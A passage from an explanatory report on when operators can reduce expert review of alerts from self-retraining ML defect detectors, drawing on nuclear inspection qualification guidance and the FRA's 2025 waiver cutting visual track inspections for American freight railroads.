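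The guidance recommends testing AI on dedicated test equipment first, then on realistic systems outside live operation, and only then in service. Operators should keep people involved in critical decisions, log the AI's inputs and outputs, and keep a backup of a known good state. They should also set performance thresholds below which they return to non-AI systems. For a railway, that could mean going back to inspections on foot, which works only if enough staff still know how to do them. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode such skills. They also recommend refining models with new data.

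Nuclear inspection guidance is stricter about learning in service. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (RP13, 2021) requires frozen software for qualification and leaves continuous learning outside its scope. It does not forbid retraining, and it outlines an arrangement in which the qualified model stays frozen while a second model learns from new inspection data. Inspectors cannot use the second model's results, but engineers can use what it has learned in the next qualified revision.

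RP13 also recommends a blind trial on data the developers have not seen, and suggests treating flaw types with few training examples as possible worst cases. A trial that included internal splits would have exposed the problem in the example. ENIQ suggests monitoring false alerts as an early warning, because unfamiliar data usually produce extra false alerts before misses become noticeable. This is less reliable for a detector that has learned to treat damage as normal. In the example, false alerts fell by a fifth as the detector lost its ability to find splits, so an unexplained fall deserves as much attention as a rise.

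The 2026 methodology has a general rule that operators should always submit technical changes to the qualification body, the independent experts who assess the inspection system. Those experts extend the certificate only if they are satisfied that the changes have not invalidated it. Retraining almost certainly counts as a technical change because it changes which defects a detector flags, but RP13 does not set out how to requalify a retrained model.

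The qualification body can be part of the operator's organisation if it is independent, which would make this kind of review practical for a railway or pipeline company. ENIQ wrote the methodology for nuclear plants but considers its principles equally applicable to other inspections. Operators have to follow the methodology only if a regulator or contract requires it, because it is not a code or standard.

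## Deciding how much expert checking can be reduced

Once a detector has passed its release tests and worked well for about a year, the operator will probably ask whether experts still need to review every alert. In the running example, this review takes most of the experts' time, and most of the alerts are false.

### What a dropped review costs

Suppose the 600 lowest-scored alerts contain three real defects. If experts stop reviewing those alerts and nobody else acts on them, the operator saves 600 reviews and misses three defects. That is 200 reviews saved per missed defect, so the change is worthwhile only if the benefit of saving 200 reviews outweighs the harm of missing one defect.

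Estimating the cost of a miss is the hard part. If a review costs £5, reviewing breaks even when the average miss costs £1,000. If a derailment costs £5 million and one miss in 1,000 leads to one, the average miss costs £5,000 and reviewing is worthwhile. If only one miss in 10,000 does, the average miss costs £500 and the reviews cost more than they save. Few operators will know which rate is closer to the truth. A dropped alert may also only delay a repair, because a train that passes every week will record the crack again, and the crack may score higher once it has grown.

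Dropping a set of reviews can look worthwhile overall even when some of them are worth keeping. Suppose the lowest 300 alerts contain half a defect a month on average, and the next 300 contain two and a half. Experts do 600 reviews per defect in the first group and 120 in the second. If a miss costs as much as 150 reviews, dropping all 600 looks worthwhile because the two groups together average 200 reviews per defect, but the operator would do better to drop only the first 300.

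The dropped alerts also affect training. If the software stores all 600 as "sound", three more defects join the 20 misses that already carry that label. If each of these wrong labels makes later versions miss g further defects, then

break-even cost of a miss = reviews saved / (defects lost × (1 + g)).

With g at 0.5, the break-even point falls from 200 reviews to 133. The operator can bring g close to zero by leaving unreviewed alerts out of training. But the next model is then trained without 597 examples of sound track that looked like a defect, and those examples help prevent false alerts.

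Dropping the alerts also saves unnecessary site visits. Reviewers who wrongly confirm 5% of the 597 false alerts send crews to 30 sound sites. If a visit costs as much as 20 reviews, avoiding these visits saves the equivalent of another 600 reviews, and the break-even cost without the training effect doubles to 400.

### How American railroads won a partial reduction

Some American freight railroads are trying a reduction on a much larger scale. Since March 2026, they have halved routine visual inspections on long stretches of track, on condition that a machine measures the same track every month.

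The machine, a track geometry measurement system (TGMS), measures the shape of the track, including the distance between the rails and their relative height, and software compares the results with legal limits. Vantuono's *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!* describes a version that the railroad BNSF mounts under locomotives, with lasers that measure the track every foot. BNSF's engineers have upgraded its software, but there is no sign that this equipment retrains on its own output. The case therefore bears on how far a machine can replace expert checks but provides no evidence about self-training.

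The national regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), normally requires a visual inspection twice a week, or once a week on some lightly used track. According to its decision letter (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025), the FRA took its first concrete step away from this rule in 2018, when it began approving test programmes at the largest railroads. The Federal Register (2024) lists six railroads with such programmes, in dockets numbered from 2018 to 2020. The programmes combined machine runs with different amounts of visual inspection, but several railroads never went below the required amount. Results from those railroads can show what extra machine runs achieve, but not whether fewer visual inspections are safe.

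In January 2021 the FRA gave BNSF a waiver to extend its programme to more routes. It refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the other programmes. The refusals led to a court case, and a federal appeals court called the FRA's reasoning "arbitrary and capricious", according to *automated track inspection goes national* by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favours the technology.

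A working group of the FRA's safety advisory committee met 11 times to review the test results. In October 2023 the FRA told the group that the programmes had shown potential safety benefits from the machines. The group still saw no way to agree, and the committee's task closed in March 2024 without a recommendation.

The railroads tried again in April 2025, when the Association of American Railroads (AAR) asked to cut visual inspections to two a month (Gordon, 2025, *TGMS Waiver Petition*). Twelve senators objected in a letter, pointing out that inspectors look for 17 kinds of problem besides geometry, such as missing spikes, and that the request would cut these checks by up to 75% (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2025). On 5 December 2025 the FRA granted a narrower waiver for five years.

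| | Railroads' request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Machine runs | At least one a month | At least one a month |
| Limit on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Limit on serious geometry defects | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours after the run, or 48 if serious | 24 hours after an expert validates the data, or at once if serious |
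| Return to the normal inspection schedule | After two months over a limit | The next inspection week |

A geometry defect here is a track condition that would require trains to slow down by at least one speed class until a crew repairs the track. A serious defect would require a drop of two or more classes.

The waiver's deadlines are not always stricter. The railroads would have counted their 72 hours from the run, whereas the FRA's 24 hours start when a qualified person has validated the data. A railroad that took 60 hours to validate the data would have 84 hours from the run. The FRA requires prompt validation but sets no specific deadline for it.

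Experts still check every alert under the waiver. An alert counts as a defect unless a qualified person finds an error in the data, such as a false jump in gauge where two rails cross. Someone must then measure each remaining defect on site. The waiver reduces only the routine visual inspections, which are the checks most likely to find what the machine missed.

### When the limits trigger a return to full inspection

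The limit of 0.1 serious defects per 100 miles equals one per 1,000 miles, so a single serious defect puts any group of lines with fewer than 1,000 miles tested over the limit. Each railroad proposes its own groups, and its choice can determine whether one defect puts a group over the limit.

The track workers' union, BMWED, says that Union Pacific divided about 2,198 track miles into ten groups. BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) reports that CSX put all of its 4,516 track miles into one group. CSX's machines tested 26,730 miles in April 2026 by covering the same track about six times.

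| Group | Miles tested in a month | Serious defects allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average Union Pacific group, tested once | 220 | 0 |
| Smallest group that can have one | 1,000 | 1 |
| CSX, at its April mileage | 26,730 | 26 |

Small groups return to full inspection often, partly by chance. If the true rate were 0.05 serious defects per 100 miles, half the limit, a group with 220 miles tested would still exceed the limit in about one month in ten. At least one of ten such groups would exceed it in two months out of three. At CSX, by contrast, one of the 40 subdivisions could have 20 serious defects in a month without triggering a return to full inspection, provided the others had no more than six between them.

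Extra testing also lowers the number of defects found per mile tested. If 30 defects a month develop on 1,000 miles of track, one run a month finds 3 per 100 miles. If the machine runs ten times a month and crews repair each defect before the next run, it finds the same 30 defects over 10,000 miles, or 0.3 per 100 miles. The track is safer because crews repair defects sooner, but defects develop just as fast.

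A more serious weakness is that the limits apply only to the defects the machine records, so they do not account for those it misses. If a group has 3 defects per 100 miles and the machine misses half of them, the recorded rate is 1.5 and the railroad keeps its reduced inspections. Because misses lower the recorded rate and false alerts raise it unless the data review removes them, a railroad in principle gains from a less sensitive machine.

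The FRA may also run its own measuring vehicles on the same lines and compare the results. It can suspend the waiver for any railroad, even one within the limits, if the equipment is inadequate or if the railroad's inspection reports differ significantly from those of federal inspectors. Railroads must report every derailment on these lines within 24 hours. They also may not make a dip legal by temporarily lowering the speed limit just before a machine run and then raising it again without making repairs.

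The federal vehicles could reveal that a railroad's machine is measuring gauge incorrectly. But the FRA has not committed to a schedule for these runs, and a second geometry measurement would not find a rotten tie that still holds the rails in place. None of the waiver's conditions require railroads to keep the software unchanged, either. The list of lines must stay the same for a year to keep the data consistent, but a mid-year software upgrade could change the defect rate without any change in the track.

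### What the two sides can show

The two sides cite ratios that seem impossible to reconcile. Gordon quotes a court's statement that BNSF's automated inspections found 200 defects for every one found by visual inspection. BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026) replies that in the first month of the waiver, inspectors found about 7.9 times as many defects as automated inspections did.

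The two ratios are based on different sets of defects. *AAR seeks FRA permission to scale back visual track inspections* (Stephens, 2025) describes the 200 as geometry defects, whereas the union counts every kind, including broken ties and loose fastenings that the machines do not measure. The two searches can overlap very little. On CSX in April, inspectors found 252 defects, none of them geometry defects, and the machines found 60 geometry defects.

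Machines usually find more geometry defects than inspectors do, but the ratio in the union's figures is far below 200 to one. In the records that BNSF submitted before reducing inspections, BMWED counted 719 defects found by machine and 156 geometry defects found by inspectors. Inspectors found at least 42 serious geometry defects, while the machines found ten. Neither method's recall can be calculated from these counts, because inspectors passed over most track more often, and a defect found by one method and then repaired can no longer be found by the other.

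The union's best-known figure has a similar problem. The union claims that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and only people can detect the other 74%. Elsewhere on the same page, the 74% is a share of the defects that inspectors identified. That leaves out any defect that only a machine found, so the figure overstates the share of defects that machines miss. Neither side's counts show which defects were likely to derail a train.

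The railroads' main evidence of improvement is that defects on track in the earlier programmes fell from 3.08 to 0.24 per 100 miles. FreightWaves quotes an AAR spokesman putting the reduction at 90% in some cases. Part of this fall could come from testing the same track more often, and Gordon does not separate that effect from a real improvement. He also argues that fewer inspections would mean fewer injuries to inspectors. The FRA wants data before it accepts this claim but made injury reporting optional, and CSX declined to report any of the optional measures.

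Accident reports give each side some support. After an Amtrak derailment killed three people near Joplin, Montana, in 2021, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that automated inspections should not "supplant an inspector physically examining a track", according to a letter from two Democrats on the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2025). But the same investigation found that BNSF's inspector had probably missed defects because of his workload, according to The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*. Frequent inspections do not help much if inspectors have too little time for each one.

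A GO train derailed at Toronto's Union Station in February 2026. *Overreliance on visual inspections may have contributed to GO train derailment* (CityNews, 2026) reports that screws across nine consecutive ties were loose, missing or degraded, which let the rail shift by about 3.5 centimetres. The transit agency's investigators noted that a visual inspection can't reliably show how firmly a screw still holds, and that the agency measured track geometry only once a year. Monthly machine runs might have picked up the shift. This supports adding machine runs to visual inspection, which the unions also want, but it doesn't show that visual inspections can safely be cut.

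Congress may settle the question first. The Secure Tracks Act, a bill the union supports, would write twice-weekly visual inspection into law. An amendment published by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) would restrict the use of any alternative that does not detect every recognised unsafe condition. Neither a geometry machine nor an inspector working by eye would meet that standard.

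### The first results, and the derailments near Altoona

Union Pacific began reduced inspections on 29 March 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines on 5 April. CSX said it would start on 1 July, and BNSF planned to add its northern lines on 5 July. Norfolk Southern joined in August. The union estimated that the July expansion would extend the waiver to nearly a third of the largest railroads' track miles.

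Most of the published figures on the first month come from BMWED's reading of the railroads' reports, so they are one party's account. According to the union's web page, inspectors found 3,170 defects and machines found 247 on Union Pacific and southern BNSF lines. The union's letter of 10 June puts the totals at about 3,573 and 454, without explaining the difference. In both versions, inspectors found many more defects overall, as expected, because they look for many more kinds.

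The reports of untested track are more worrying. According to the letter, BNSF reported more than 1,000 untested miles and Union Pacific more than 100. The waiver lets a machine run replace a visual inspection, so track that misses its monthly run should not get fewer visual inspections. BMWED writes that the FRA had to monitor these gaps to make sure it didn't.

Three of Union Pacific's ten groups exceeded the limit for serious defects in the first month. A single serious defect would put a group of about 220 miles over the limit, so the result may be due as much to the small size of the groups as to the condition of the track. Under the waiver, those groups should have returned to the normal schedule the following week. BMWED does not report whether they did.

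In CSX's baseline data, inspectors sent to verify defects the machine had reported did not find 33% of them, according to railroad officials. These could be machine errors or real defects that the inspectors could not see. The machine measures track under the weight of a train, and a tie may sink under that weight and spring back before an inspector arrives.

BMWED also reports three derailments on Union Pacific's waiver lines in just over a month. They are weak evidence about the effect of fewer inspections unless we know what caused them and how many derailments those lines usually have.

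The derailments near Altoona, Pennsylvania, have drawn more attention but are even harder to connect with the waiver. Norfolk Southern trains derailed there on 6 February, 7 March, 11 August, 23 October and 1 December 2026. The Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern cars derail again in Altoona* (2026) counts 20 derailments in the county since 2014, so five in one year is unusual. The railroad reported a mechanical cause for one of the first two and a track problem for the other, according to WPSU's *See video* (2026). No cause seems to have been published for the last three.

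The waiver took effect on the Altoona line on 2 August, after the first two derailments. Norfolk Southern says it has not reduced visual inspections in the region and uses the machines only to supplement them, according to Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). If that is right, even the derailments after 2 August are not evidence about the effect of reducing visual inspections.

### Reducing checks in stages

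The American case suggests a few rules for an operator that wants to review fewer alerts from a detector that retrains itself. The first is to check every alert until there are enough records to decide. If the lowest 600 alerts produce three defects in one month, the 95% interval for the true monthly average is about 0.6 to 8.8, so the break-even cost of a miss could be anywhere from 68 to 970 times the cost of a review. After a year at the same rate, with 36 defects, that range narrows to about 145 to 286 times.

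Before the first cut in reviews, the operator should write down what it assumes a miss costs, which alerts it will stop reviewing, and what result would make it resume those reviews. Choosing a fair limit is harder once the savings are in the budget. Starting small, such as by ending review of only the 300 lowest-ranked alerts, also limits the damage if the estimate is wrong.

Full checking should resume automatically. The railroads wanted two months to bring a line back within the limits, to allow for repairs made too late to show up in the first month's results. Under their proposal, a line in poor condition could have had four visual inspections in that time instead of the usual 17 or so. The FRA refused because allowing the delay would not adequately protect against derailment.

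The trigger also needs information that does not depend on the detector's own alerts or scores. Apart from the audit of unflagged windows, the simplest source is a random sample of the alerts that experts would otherwise skip. Suppose the operator stops full review of the 600 lowest-ranked alerts but still checks a random sample of them. The table shows how well the operator could detect a rise from three defects a month to 12, if reviewers make no mistakes.

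| Reviews kept a month | Return to full review after this many defects in three months | Chance of a false alarm in three months | Chance of detecting the rise in three months |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 | 3 | 6% | 70% |
| 120 | 5 | 4% | 84% |
| 300 | 9 | 4% | 99% |

Keeping 120 of the 600 reviews seems a reasonable compromise, since it preserves four fifths of the saving. For a dangerous type of defect, the operator could restore full review as soon as one appears in the sample.

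Accidents are a much slower signal. Suppose a network normally has four derailments a year caused by track defects. It would have eight or more by chance in about one year in 20, so eight would be a sensible trigger. But if the true rate doubled to eight a year, the count would still be below the trigger in about 45% of years.

A comparison group would also help. BNSF's southern lines started three months before its northern lines were due to start, but the two regions differ in weather and traffic. An operator could instead choose at random which routes get fewer reviews first and compare them with the rest.

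Each retrained version ranks the alerts differently. The 600 lowest-ranked alerts may be the safest to leave unreviewed in the June version, but in July they may include a type of crack that used to score highly. The operator can check for this before release by running the new version on stored windows that experts have already reviewed in full. If confirmed defects now fall in the group that experts no longer review, the operator should return to full review for that version. With monthly retraining, these checks may take up much of the time saved by reducing review, which is a good reason to retrain less often.

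A reversal rule also needs people to carry it out. Restoring 600 reviews a month would take the whole team eight days a month at 75 reviews a day. An operator that has already cut the team to fit the lighter workload will not be able to do this. It would be safer to keep the reviewers for the first year and have them give dismissed alerts a second reading, which keeps them in practice and may recover some of the 18 defects they wrongly dismiss each month.
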